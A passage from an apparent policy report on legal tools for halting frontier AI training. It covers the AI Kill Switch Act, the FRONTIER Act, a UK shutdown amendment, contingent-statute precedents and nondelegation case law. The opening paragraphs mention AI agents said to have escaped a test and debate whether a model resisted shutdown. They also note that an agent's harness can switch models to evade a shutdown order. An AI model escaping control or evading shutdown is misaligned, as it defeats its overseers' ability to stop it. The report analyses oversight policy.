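A more serious problem is that the bill might not cover either of the incidents its sponsors cite. OpenAI's agents were in a test, and the bill excludes structured testing, though officials could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. Anthropic's model had not caused deaths or large losses, resisted a shutdown, or clearly escaped anyone's control. This uncertainty supports Klaassen and Frazier's complaint in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified, although this bill does settle who decides.

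Other critics doubt that a shutdown order would work. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an AI agent combines a model with a "harness", a small program that gives it memory and tools. If officials shut down one company's model, the harness can connect to another's, perhaps in China. Nguyen thinks only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he and Derek Bambauer dismiss the bill as policy based on science fiction.

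Perez's separate study of 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm gives the doubters some support. Among incidents where a stop was possible but nobody stopped the system, the study found that legal authority rather than technology was missing in 506 of 632 cases. But for agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35. This is a reason to require companies to build the ability to stop their systems, as the bill does, and to expect less from the power to issue orders. However, the sample is small, and of those 30 cases only six involved software agents, while half involved vehicles.

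The objection is much weaker against a training halt. An agent can switch models in seconds, but a frontier training run needs a large cluster of chips in known buildings. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in the same article that stopping AI at a single data centre "could be trivially easy", for example by cutting the power. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches for AI agents would endanger critical infrastructure, and likens them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan for encryption hardware with a way in for investigators. A training halt avoids this security problem because the operator's own staff can end the run, without a remote switch that hackers might seize.

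Thierer also objects that American law does not bind Chinese developers, so the bill could put American companies at a disadvantage. That would be a reason to prefer an international halt that includes China over a purely American restriction.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), concerns AI development before release, so it sounds closer to a halt. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion piece on Lieu's website, describes the bill as a national standard with duties that depend on a developer's size. These duties include publishing model cards (summaries of what a model can do and how its maker tested it), managing risks, and reporting incidents that could lead to a catastrophe.

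Reporting and auditing duties would give officials more information about who is building what, which would help them find the companies a halt must stop. But the duties do not themselves authorise anyone to stop a training run.

Neither bill appears to have become law. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described the Kill Switch Act as stalled in September, when some Senate Republicans opposed such measures, and Perez confirms that it had not passed by early October. His survey does not list the FRONTIER Act among enacted instruments. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

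In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", including of models still in training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2026 he asked a panel of experts to consider kill switches again.

### The British amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends the country's cybersecurity rules to data centres. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the bill, and UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. The campaign group ControlAI worked with him on the amendment, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and MPs from several parties supported it.

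Under the amendment, ministers could make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an emergency. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- the use or operation of a deployed AI system caused the problem or contributed to it;
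- the problem poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

A deployed system is one available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Neither activating a treaty nor training an unreleased model would meet this test. Once an emergency existed, however, the amendment would be more useful than the American bill, because the Secretary of State could shut down the whole data centre, including any training there. The wording does not limit this power to the site that caused the emergency, although a court would probably expect some connection between the site and the emergency. If a disaster involving a deployed system had led states to activate the halt, ministers could use the amendment for the first few days.

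The amendment also covers preparing for a shutdown and restarting afterwards, which most of the laws in Perez's survey do not. Data-centre operators would need shutdown equipment, a secure line to the government and regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The Secretary of State would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel requirements or order compensation when officials used enforcement powers.

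The bill might miss smaller clusters. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it regulates data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. If those limits also applied to shutdowns, a site would need more than about 700 H100s to qualify, whereas the draft treaty requires owners to declare clusters of more than 16.

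MPs debated the bill on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), and it went to the House of Lords without Sobel's power. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar power, calling it a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea in September on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

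On 19 October the UK government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Detailed regulations would follow after consultation. Those powers could help verify a halt, but inspection alone would not stop a company from training. The bill was still before Parliament in late October.

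Sobel planned a separate AI Security Bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. That aim is much closer to the treaty's, but such a bill has little chance of passing without the government's support.

### The five tests

| Test | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to domestic training | Doubtful, even after a covered incident | Only by shutting down a data centre in an emergency involving a deployed system |
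| Takes effect within days | Yes, after an incident | Yes, if ministers have already made the regulations |
| Binds owners of chips and data centres | Only if they also sell access to a covered system | Yes, possibly above a size limit |
| Permits inspection | Yes, by US officials checking compliance | Officials could enter to close a site, but the text gives foreign inspectors no access |
| Can last for years | Doubtful, because the order must be proportionate to the incident | Doubtful, because the power is for emergencies |

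## Statutes that take effect on a stated condition

The shutdown bills in Washington and London would give an official a new power to use after an incident. A legislature that knows what it wants to ban can instead pass the ban in advance and make it apply only if a stated event occurs. Congress has written laws this way since the 1790s, mostly about foreign trade, and courts have generally upheld them. Whether such a law still works after years of disuse is less certain.

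### What makes a statute contingent

A legislature passes a contingent statute in full, but its rules take effect only if a stated condition is met, which may never happen. Anyone can read in advance what the statute would forbid, whom it would bind and what the penalties would be. An official decides only whether the condition has been met and can't change the rules.

Several other kinds of law are easy to confuse with a contingent statute. The clauses below show how each might be worded in a law on AI training.

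| Kind of law | Example | What is still open after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent statute | "No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP once the President proclaims that the halt agreement has been activated." | Whether the ban will ever apply |
| Delegated rulemaking power | "The Secretary may limit AI training as necessary to protect the public." | What the ban will say |
| Delayed start date | "This ban applies from 1 January 2028." | Nothing |
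| Sunset clause | "This ban ends on 1 January 2038." | Whether the legislature will renew it |
| Incorporation of future rules | "No one may train a model above the limit that the Coalition Technical Body sets from time to time." | What the ban will say, which an outside body decides |

The draft treaty's limits will need revising, so a legislature might well write a halt statute that activates its ban on a stated condition and also lets the treaty's technical body adjust the threshold. Letting that body adjust the threshold is legally riskier than the condition, because an outside body would then be changing what the law forbids.

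### How courts came to accept conditional laws

The oldest American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1813 decision in *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States*. Congress had banned imports from Britain and France because both were interfering with American shipping. The ban expired on 1 May 1810, and on the same day Congress provided that if one country stopped violating America's neutral trade and the other did not do the same within three months, the ban would revive against the second country. President Madison proclaimed on 2 November 1810 that France had complied. Britain did not follow, so the ban revived against it on 2 February 1811, and officials in New Orleans seized a cargo from Liverpool.

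Joseph Ingersoll, the cargo claimant's lawyer, argued that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the president. The government answered that Congress had only specified what would count as evidence of a fact. The Court sided with the government and saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law "either expressly or conditionally".

Ingersoll had two other complaints that a drafter should take seriously. The statute required the president to announce that one country had complied, but it did not require anyone to announce that the other had failed to. "Every man was to ascertain the fact for himself", he said. He also argued that the statute was unfair to a merchant who had sailed in December and could not know whether the ban would be in force when he landed. Congress responded to both problems in March 1811 by confirming that the ban applied until the president proclaimed a change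 in British policy, and by exempting American-owned ships and goods that had left Britain before 2 February. The claimant still lost, because he had not proved that the goods were American. A halt statute would need a similar transitional rule for training runs already under way.

The episode also shows how easily a finding can be wrong. In April 1809, under the earlier ban, Madison proclaimed that Britain had withdrawn its offending orders. He relied on an arrangement with the British envoy, David Erskine, and had to revoke the proclamation after London disavowed the arrangement. Historians generally think he was also mistaken about France in 1810, because Napoleon's government had made only a conditional promise and kept seizing American ships. The Court did not ask whether the 1810 proclamation was true.

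In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a much vaguer condition. Congress had let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides enter the country duty-free. If the president found that a country exporting these goods charged "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American products, he had to suspend duty-free entry for that country's goods and apply duties Congress had already fixed. The majority called the president "the mere agent of the law-making department", who only declared that the condition had been met. It also listed similar laws going back to George Washington's presidency, including an 1866 ban on cattle imports that would lapse once officials judged that the imports would not spread disease.

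Justice Lamar, joined by Chief Justice Fuller, thought the 1890 law left too much to the president. He described the import law in the *Aurora* case as "purely contingent", because it defined a future event and left the president only to determine whether it had happened. Under the 1890 law, the president decided whether another country's tariffs were unreasonable and how long the suspension should last, which Lamar considered choices about trade policy.

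In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a tariff law whose condition was a calculation. The president had to adjust, by no more than half, any tariff that did not make up the difference between production costs at home and abroad. The Tariff Commission first had to investigate and hear the interested parties. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. The Court reasoned that Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the president to follow, a phrase that became the standard test for delegation. Chief Justice Taft added that Congress may leave the timing of a law to an executive official when the right moment depends on future conditions. He noted that state legislatures often left the timing to a local vote.

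In the leading Commonwealth case, the outside decision-maker had more freedom than in any of these. An 1869 act removed the Garo Hills in north-east India from the ordinary courts, starting on whatever day the Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal chose. It also let him extend the arrangement to neighbouring hills, which he did. A local official there convicted a man named Burah of murder. The High Court in Calcutta decided by four to three that it could hear his appeal, because the power to extend the act was an invalid delegation. The Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, disagreed in *Her Majesty The Queen Vs Burah* (1878). It held that the legislature had decided what should happen and had legislated "conditionally", which was "no uncommon thing". It added that the legislature could not have created a new lawmaking body with general powers.

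| Case | Condition | Who found that it had occurred | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brig Aurora* | One country respects neutral trade and the other does not follow within three months | The president for the first part, nobody for the second | An expired import ban revived |
| *Burah* | An official thinks the change desirable | The same official | A district left the ordinary courts |
| *Field* | Another country's duties are unequal and unreasonable | The president | Duties fixed by Congress applied |
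| *Hampton* | A tariff does not equalise production costs | The president, after an investigation | The tariff changed within a set range |

A halt statute could be closer to the *Aurora* law than to the others if it took effect when states activated an agreement. A president can ascertain that event, and Lamar would probably have accepted it as a condition. A trigger that required the president to decide whether AI training had become too dangerous would be more like the one in *Field*. In each of these cases the decision-maker belonged to the legislature's own system of government, so letting an international body make the finding raises a separate constitutional question.

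### A nuclear test ban that lifts if another state tests

The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment of 1992 banned American nuclear testing but let a foreign test lift the ban, whereas a dormant halt statute would start a ban when its condition was met. Congress added the amendment to an energy and water spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October, nine days after the most recent American nuclear test. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), it banned testing until July 1993, set conditions on any tests after that, and banned testing again after September 1996 "unless another nation tested".

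The final ban lasted about twenty months. It was to end if "a foreign state" conducted a test after 30 September 1996, and India did so in May 1998. Pakistan followed within weeks, and North Korea has tested six times since 2006. The United States has not carried out another nuclear explosion. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes the moratorium as a voluntary policy that successive presidents have continued. Restraint has also been easier to maintain because computer models and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction have kept officials confident in the arsenal.

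An earlier presidential condition had even less effect. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the nuclear testing moratorium "as long as no other nation tests", in the words of the Congressional Research Service (2003). China tested three months later, but Clinton kept the moratorium. He could do so because a president can ignore a condition he set himself, though he can't revive a statutory ban that has lapsed.

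The clause has other defects that would be serious in a halt. Any state's test lifts the ban, even if that state is not a rival and the main rivals are still complying. If an AI halt statute were written the same way, one small country's training run could release every American developer from a halt that China was observing. The ban also does not return if the foreign state stops testing. Finally, the clause does not define a test or appoint anyone to decide whether one has taken place. Since 2019 the State Department has reported that Russia conducted experiments with a small nuclear yield. If India's testing had not already lifted the ban, American lawyers would now be arguing about whether those experiments did.

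People are confused even about whether the ban still applies. The testing clause in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* reads as though it might, because it does not mention that several states have tested. In December 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that a pending defence bill would end the moratorium, but the words it quoted had been law since 1992, and Congress was apparently just moving them to another part of the Code.

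The question became urgent in October 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing because other countries were doing so. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions for the time being, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Democratic senators introduced a bill to stop the president from resuming explosive tests on his own (Stars and Stripes, 2025), which they would have had less reason to do if the 1992 ban were still in force.

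Representative Steven Horsford of Nevada, where most American tests took place, proposed a replacement in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Horsford, 2026). It would start a new ban on enactment and define an explosive test as one that releases any energy from a self-sustaining fission reaction. A foreign test would no longer lift the ban by itself. The president would also have to give Congress 180 days' notice and win a joint resolution, with two-thirds of the Senate in favour. This removes the risk that a minor violation ends the ban, but it makes a quick response to a serious one impossible. The delay may not matter much for nuclear testing, since the government would need two to three years to prepare a test. It may matter more for an AI halt, because a developer with idle chips could resume training the same day.

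### Canada's act for a treaty that never took effect

Canada's Parliament passed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act in December 1998, and Canada ratified the treaty two weeks later. The act would prohibit nuclear explosions and provide for a national authority and international inspections. It is close in purpose to a dormant halt statute because it would make a treaty's ban binding on people and companies under domestic law. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and it lacks ratification by nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia. The Canadian cabinet has never brought the act into force.

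The act takes effect on a date the cabinet fixes by order, not automatically when the treaty does. *Burah* clearly allows this arrangement. Other parties to a halt might worry about it, because a government that changed its mind could avoid its obligations by not issuing the order. They might also worry about a government that brought only part of the act into force. In 1969 the Canadian cabinet brought a new breath-testing law for drivers into force without a clause that required police to offer the driver a sample of his own breath. The Supreme Court of Canada narrowly upheld the decision. A cabinet with the same freedom over a halt statute could start the ban but leave out the developer's right to a hearing or the inspections.

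Canada has a good way to keep Parliament from forgetting such laws. Under the Statutes Repeal Act of 2008, a law that has been out of force for about ten years is automatically repealed unless the cabinet brings it into force or either house of Parliament votes to keep it. The test-ban act has survived because ministers have asked for extensions. Each time, someone in government has to explain why the law is still needed, but nobody has to check whether its contents are still adequate. That omission has been harmless for the test-ban act because nuclear explosions have not changed much since 1998, but an AI law's compute threshold could be badly out of date within three years.

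### Sanctions when the Security Council calls for them

Section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 is the best American example of a law whose powers depend on an international decision. If the UN Security Council calls on the United States to apply economic sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the president may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" economic relations and communications with the foreign country concerned. He does not need to declare an emergency. Strictly, this is a conditional power and not a contingent statute, because the president can choose whether to act and writes the detailed rules himself.

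No president used section 5 for more than twenty years, because the Security Council ordered no mandatory sanctions. In 1965 a white minority government in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain. On 16 December 1966 the Council ordered states to stop buying Rhodesian chrome and several other goods. President Johnson implemented the sanctions less than three weeks later, with an executive order under section 5 on 5 January 1967. The Council widened the sanctions in 1968, and Johnson issued a second order.

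Congress undid part of the sanctions on Rhodesia in 1971. The Byrd Amendment stopped the president from blocking imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country if the United States was importing the same material from a communist one. American companies were buying chrome from the Soviet Union, so the government had to let in Rhodesian chrome, which it did from January 1972.

Representative Charles Diggs and other opponents of the Rhodesian government sued Treasury Secretary George Shultz over imports from Rhodesia. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that they could bring the case and that the imports violated America's obligations under the UN Charter. It still ruled against them, because American courts apply a later statute when it clearly conflicts with an earlier treaty. The judges said that the other branches of government could not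 stop Congress from overriding a treaty in this way. The United States remained in open breach until Congress repealed the exemption for Rhodesian imports in March 1977.

A dormant halt statute would have the same weakness, because an automatic trigger protects a halt only from delay at the start. Congress could still exempt one favoured laboratory two years after the statute took effect, and no American court would enforce the treaty over the exemption.

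Section 5 itself would do little to stop the training run in the running example. The Security Council would first have to order sanctions, which any of its five permanent members could veto. Even then, the power covers only dealings between Americans and a foreign country or its people, so at most it would reach the data centre abroad. Its one advantage over IEEPA there is that it has no exception for information, so a president could use it to block the transfer of model weights without arguing about whether they are informational materials.

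### Germany's dormant defence laws

Germany has gone further than most democracies in writing its emergency laws beforehand. In 1968 it added Article 80a to the Basic Law, its constitution. A defence law can state that officials may apply it only in accordance with that article. The law is then on the books in full, but officials may not use it until one of the following happens:

- The country is formally in a state of defence, which normally means that an armed attack has occurred or is imminent.
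- The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, finds that a "state of tension" exists. This takes two-thirds of the votes cast and makes all such laws available at once.
- The Bundestag specifically approves the use of a particular law, usually by a simple majority.
- An international body makes a decision under a treaty of alliance, and the German government agrees to it.

The alliance route is the most relevant to a halt. It lets an international body's decision activate domestic law, but only if the national government consents, and the Bundestag can end the resulting measures by a majority of its members. This allows the executive and the international body to act quickly, subject to parliamentary control afterwards. Another country could adopt this arrangement in a halt statute without copying the constitutional article.

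Germany could not simply use Article 80a for a halt. The drafters had NATO in mind, and an agreement with China to stop training AI is not a treaty of alliance in the usual sense. The article also activates only laws about defence, including the protection of civilians. One of these, an economic security law from the 1960s, lets ministers regulate how businesses produce, supply and use goods. Its purpose is to keep the army and population supplied, so it has the same difficulty as the Defense Production Act.

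Nobody knows how well the system works, because Germany has never declared a state of tension or defence. The government did not use the alliance route either when NATO invoked its mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Parliament has updated some of the dormant laws, replacing the one on food supplies in 2017, but it has left others largely unchanged.

Conscription provides the best evidence of what happens to the offices and records that a dormant law depends on. Germany suspended the draft in 2011 but provided for it to resume automatically in a state of tension or defence. It then closed the local offices that had registered and examined recruits. When officials began to worry about a war with Russia, the statute still imposed a duty to serve, but the armed forces had no current register of the people it covered. Since January 2026, a new law has required young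 men to complete a questionnaire so that the armed forces can rebuild the register.

### Do unused laws still work?

American abortion law is the largest recent test of dormant bans on private conduct. It shows that a ban can take effect within hours of its condition being met, even seventeen years after it passed. Thirteen states had laws that would ban most abortions if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which it did on 24 June 2022. South Dakota's ban, passed in 2005, applied immediately. Missouri's needed a formal opinion from the attorney general, who issued it the same day.

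Other states had more trouble. A judge blocked Utah's ban three days after the ruling. North Dakota's attorney general started a thirty-day countdown soon after the Supreme Court published its opinion, but a state judge held that he should have waited for the Court's formal judgment, which came a month later. The condition legislators chose had seemed unmistakable, but it could refer to either date. An AI halt would have more possible trigger dates, such as the date of the vote to activate it, the date of the written notice and the day a government receives that notice.

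| Law | Did the condition occur? | How well has the law been maintained? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear test ban | Yes, in 1998 | The ban reads as if it might still apply | It lifted as written, but policy kept the moratorium going |
| Canada's test-ban act | No | Ministers seek exemptions from repeal | Untested |
| UN Participation Act, section 5 | Yes, from 1966 | Still in force | Yes, until Congress overrode it |
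| Laws under Article 80a | No | Unevenly, and the draft lost its offices | Untested |
| State abortion bans | Yes, in 2022 | Some had waited 17 years | Within hours in some states, blocked or delayed in others |

These laws worked best when the state only had to forbid something and already knew whom to tell. Missouri had few abortion clinics, and it had prosecutors in every county. In the running example, a dormant ban would be nearly as simple. The president would publish a finding, and the developer and cloud company would have to stop the American half of the run that day, under rules they could have read years earlier. The treaty's chip inventory is more like the German draft, because it needs up-to-date records, trained staff and regular contact with owners. A legislature could leave the ban dormant but have the registration duties take effect as soon as the law passed.

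Publishing the statute in advance gives developers who think activation is likely time to rush to finish a training run or move chips to a country with no such law. In 1810, merchants had three months' warning that the import ban might revive, and could use that time to ship goods. A short interval between the finding and the ban would limit this, although the statute can't stop developers from guessing early and acting before the finding.

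The technical content would need the most updating. A dormant statute written in 2023 would probably have used the 10²⁶ FLOP figure from President Biden's executive order of that year. If states activated a halt today on the terms of MIRI's draft treaty, that statute would take effect on time but still permit training runs a hundred times larger than the treaty allows.

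## Constitutional limits on letting an outside decision activate a law

Other governments would have most confidence in a halt statute that took effect as soon as the treaty's own institutions voted to activate the halt. But the older cases on conditional laws all involved domestic decision-makers, so a developer about to lose a training run would argue that a vote by an international body is different. The government's defence would be:

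1. A legislature may pass a law that takes effect only if a stated event occurs.
2. A decision by an international body to activate a halt is such an event.
3. A law that takes effect on that decision is therefore valid.

American courts have accepted the first premise since 1813, and *Field v. Clark* and the cases that followed it make that premise hard to dispute. The second is much easier to dispute.

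### Can a political decision be the event?

In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) the Supreme Court accepted a vote as the trigger for a federal law. The law let the agriculture secretary require inspection of tobacco at auction markets only where two-thirds of the growers who voted were in favour. The growers were deciding whether they wanted inspection, not establishing a fact, and the result bound warehouse owners who had no vote. The Court still held that Congress had made the law itself and had merely attached a condition. Appeals courts have also upheld a law under which federal officials can allow casinos on certain tribal land only if the state's governor agrees.

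The premise would also justify laws that no court should accept. If Congress enacted the sentence "No one may do anything that the Coalition Technical Body forbids," each of the body's decisions would be an event with a date, but Congress would have decided nothing about AI. In *Currin*, by contrast, Congress had settled what inspection involved before anyone voted. A political decision can therefore serve as the event only if the legislature has already fixed what follows from it. A vote that starts a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP meets that condition, but a vote that chooses the threshold does not.

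A developer would also point out that growers and governors are Americans subject to American law, while most members of a treaty body answer to other governments. The government's reply would depend on the body's voting rules. If activation requires the consent of the United States, an American official takes part in the decision and can be held responsible for it at home. If other states could activate the halt over American objections, the government would have to defend a ban on American companies that no American official had supported.

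### How much Congress may leave to others

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to someone else. It is a weak limit in practice, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down a statute only twice, both times in 1935, as the Harvard Law Review comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* notes. Congress normally satisfies the doctrine by giving an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, the test from *Hampton*.

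The U.S. Supreme Court most recently restated these limits in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute doesn't set a rate, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculates one every quarter, using projections from the private company that runs the fund. In early 2022 the rate was 25.2% of the companies' relevant revenue. A consumer group argued that Congress had given its power to the FCC, and that the FCC had given it to the private company. The Court rejected both arguments 6–3.

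The statute describes the subsidised service as "an evolving level" that the FCC should revise as technology changes. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted this because the FCC must always apply the same criteria, such as whether a service is essential, widely used and affordable. A halt statute could similarly let an American regulator lower the compute threshold as training methods improve, if Congress stated what the threshold was meant to prevent and what evidence would justify a change.

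The private company only proposes figures. The FCC can revise them before it publishes the rate, and then has 14 days to change the rate before it takes effect. Kagan contrasted two Depression-era coal laws. The Court struck down one that let some producers set rules for the rest of the industry, and upheld one that let producers make recommendations to an agency with the final say. The treaty's technical body could likewise recommend new thresholds to an American regulator. The analogy isn't perfect, because these cases concern private companies and the technical body would represent governments.

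The Supreme Court also rejected a lower court's holding that the two delegations were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. That ruling should help a government defend a statute that relies on the president, who in turn relies on a treaty body.

Congress must give more guidance, however, when a power can "affect the entire national economy" than when it concerns a narrow technical question. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, suggests lower courts may develop this idea of proportionality further. A ban with a fixed threshold should still be constitutional, because it leaves officials very little to decide. A power to restrict whatever research seems dangerous would need much more detailed limits.

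Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented. Gorsuch's earlier dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) had proposed a stricter test than the intelligible principle, but it would still let Congress make a rule depend on fact-finding by the executive, and it cited *Brig Aurora* with approval. A president who certified that a treaty body had voted would be finding a fact, but deciding that AI training had become too dangerous would be a policy choice, which Gorsuch's test would probably not allow Congress to hand to him. This distinction matters little under the majority's approach, but it could become decisive if the Court changed its mind. The Cato Institute argues that nothing in the precedents prevents the Court from striking down a delegation in a future case.

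### Does foreign affairs make a difference?

Government lawyers would also cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Bolivia and Paraguay were at war, and Congress had made it a crime to sell them arms in the United States if President Roosevelt found that a ban might help restore peace. He did, and prosecutors charged an American company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The Court upheld the law. It had limited the delegation of domestic powers in two cases the year before, but Sokol (2024) explains that the Court declined to extend those limits to foreign affairs.

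The precedent resembles an AI halt in that the president's finding was a political judgment and the ban applied to sales by an American company. But the arms were going to a foreign war, whereas a domestic training run may have no foreign customer or destination. The government would have to argue that the statute concerns foreign affairs because it carries out an agreement with other states. That argument is reasonable, but accepting it would let Congress avoid the usual limits on delegation for almost any industry, as long as there was a treaty about it.

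Justice Kavanaugh, concurring in *Consumers' Research*, gave the nondelegation doctrine little or no role in national security and foreign policy. No other justice joined his opinion, as The New Republic points out, and lower courts don't have to follow it.

### Why clear wording solves one problem and exposes another

The major questions doctrine concerns whether Congress clearly granted a power, not whether it could constitutionally grant it. The federal eviction moratorium during the coronavirus pandemic shows how the doctrine could defeat an AI halt ordered under an old statute. Congress banned many evictions early in the pandemic, and after that ban lapsed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed its own under a 1944 law that lets officials make rules to stop disease from spreading between states. The measures that the law gives as examples include fumigation and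 pest extermination.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the CDC's moratorium in place by a single vote. Kavanaugh thought it was unlawful but voted to keep it because it had only weeks left to run. The CDC then issued another, which the Court ended on 26 August in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The majority thought the 1944 law plainly didn't allow the moratorium, and added that the scope of the power the CDC claimed would have counted against it even if the wording had been unclear.

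The Court reasoned similarly about the coal plan in *West Virginia v. EPA*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had based the plan on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in a rarely used provision, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass comparable programmes.

A statute that forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP avoids this objection because Congress would clearly have meant to ban such training. The doctrine would still threaten a statute that told the president to "take all measures necessary to carry out the halt agreement". Only three justices relied on the doctrine in the tariff case, but just one of them, Gorsuch, was also among the three dissenters in *Consumers' Research*. A vague statute could therefore lose votes from both groups, for different reasons.

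Clear wording, however, makes it harder for courts to avoid the constitutional question. When a statute is vague, judges can read it narrowly and not decide whether a broader power would be constitutional. If Congress expressly ordered companies to obey whatever a treaty body decided, no narrower reading would be available, and the court would have to decide whether Congress may do that.

### The Montreal Protocol case

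The nearest American precedent on decisions by a treaty body is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided in 2006 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol banned its production and consumption in developed countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" that the treaty's parties agreed to at later meetings. In 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which 7,659 tonnes could be new production and the rest had to come from existing stocks. Each country was also supposed to use up available stocks and take every feasible step to reduce its needs.

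The EPA authorised the maximum amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because the agency had not subtracted the full stockpile from new production or rechecked whether the total was as low as feasible. It argued that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to follow the protocol, and that the protocol let the parties settle the details later, so their later decisions also bound the EPA.

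The court disagreed. Judge Randolph reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed a treaty to change without the Senate's consent. He imagined that the United States signed a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and that the three countries later met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody, he argued, would think American drivers had to obey that limit. He called the critical-use provision an "agreement to agree" and treated the later decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiation.

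Randolph read the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether Congress can make such decisions binding, and said the decisions were not law "without congressional action". Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the ruling was narrow. He left open whether a ruling by an international tribunal would bind the United States if it had promised to obey one. *Medellin* largely answered that question two years later, at least for treaties without implementing legislation. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, questioned whether decisions like those on methyl bromide were only political commitments.

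Scholars have disagreed about such delegations for decades. Randolph cites both Julian Ku, who worries that they weaken the Constitution's checks on who exercises federal power, and Edward Swaine, who is more favourable, partly because giving some power to an international body spreads it out instead of concentrating it in the president. Curtis Bradley has proposed that courts presume an international body's decisions have no domestic effect until American institutions act on them. That approach is close to Randolph's and suits a halt fairly well because it makes clear what Congress has to do.

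Congress has already passed laws that let an outside decision trigger action in the United States. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up the phase-out of an ozone-depleting chemical if the parties to the Montreal Protocol change it to require a faster schedule. Under the Controlled Substances Act, when a UN commission votes to bring a drug under an international treaty, the attorney general must restrict the drug if the treaty requires it, but chooses which American controls to apply. In both cases the outside decision requires an American official to act, and that official's rule or order then binds companies and individuals.

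The Clean Air Act also uses a riskier technique, defining the protocol to include "adjustments", which the parties can adopt without a new ratification. Both sides in the methyl bromide case agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, so the court never ruled on whether an adjustment can change American law by itself. When the parties to the protocol adjusted the methyl bromide schedule in 1997, Congress passed a new law tying the EPA to the protocol as it stood on 21 October 1998. A halt statute that referred to the treaty as it stood on a fixed date would be safer in court, but Congress would need to amend it whenever the treaty changed.

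| What the treaty body decides | What Congress has already settled | Likely risk in an American court |
|---|---|---|
| That the halt has begun | The ban, threshold and penalties | Low, if an American official certifies the decision |
| A new compute threshold | A permitted range and the grounds for a change | Moderate, and lower if an American regulator must adopt the new number |
| Which research to ban | Only that people must obey the body's list | High |

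The research restrictions in Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty fall in the last row. Congress would need to define the banned research itself, or give a regulator detailed criteria and let the technical body advise.

### Who may make the finding

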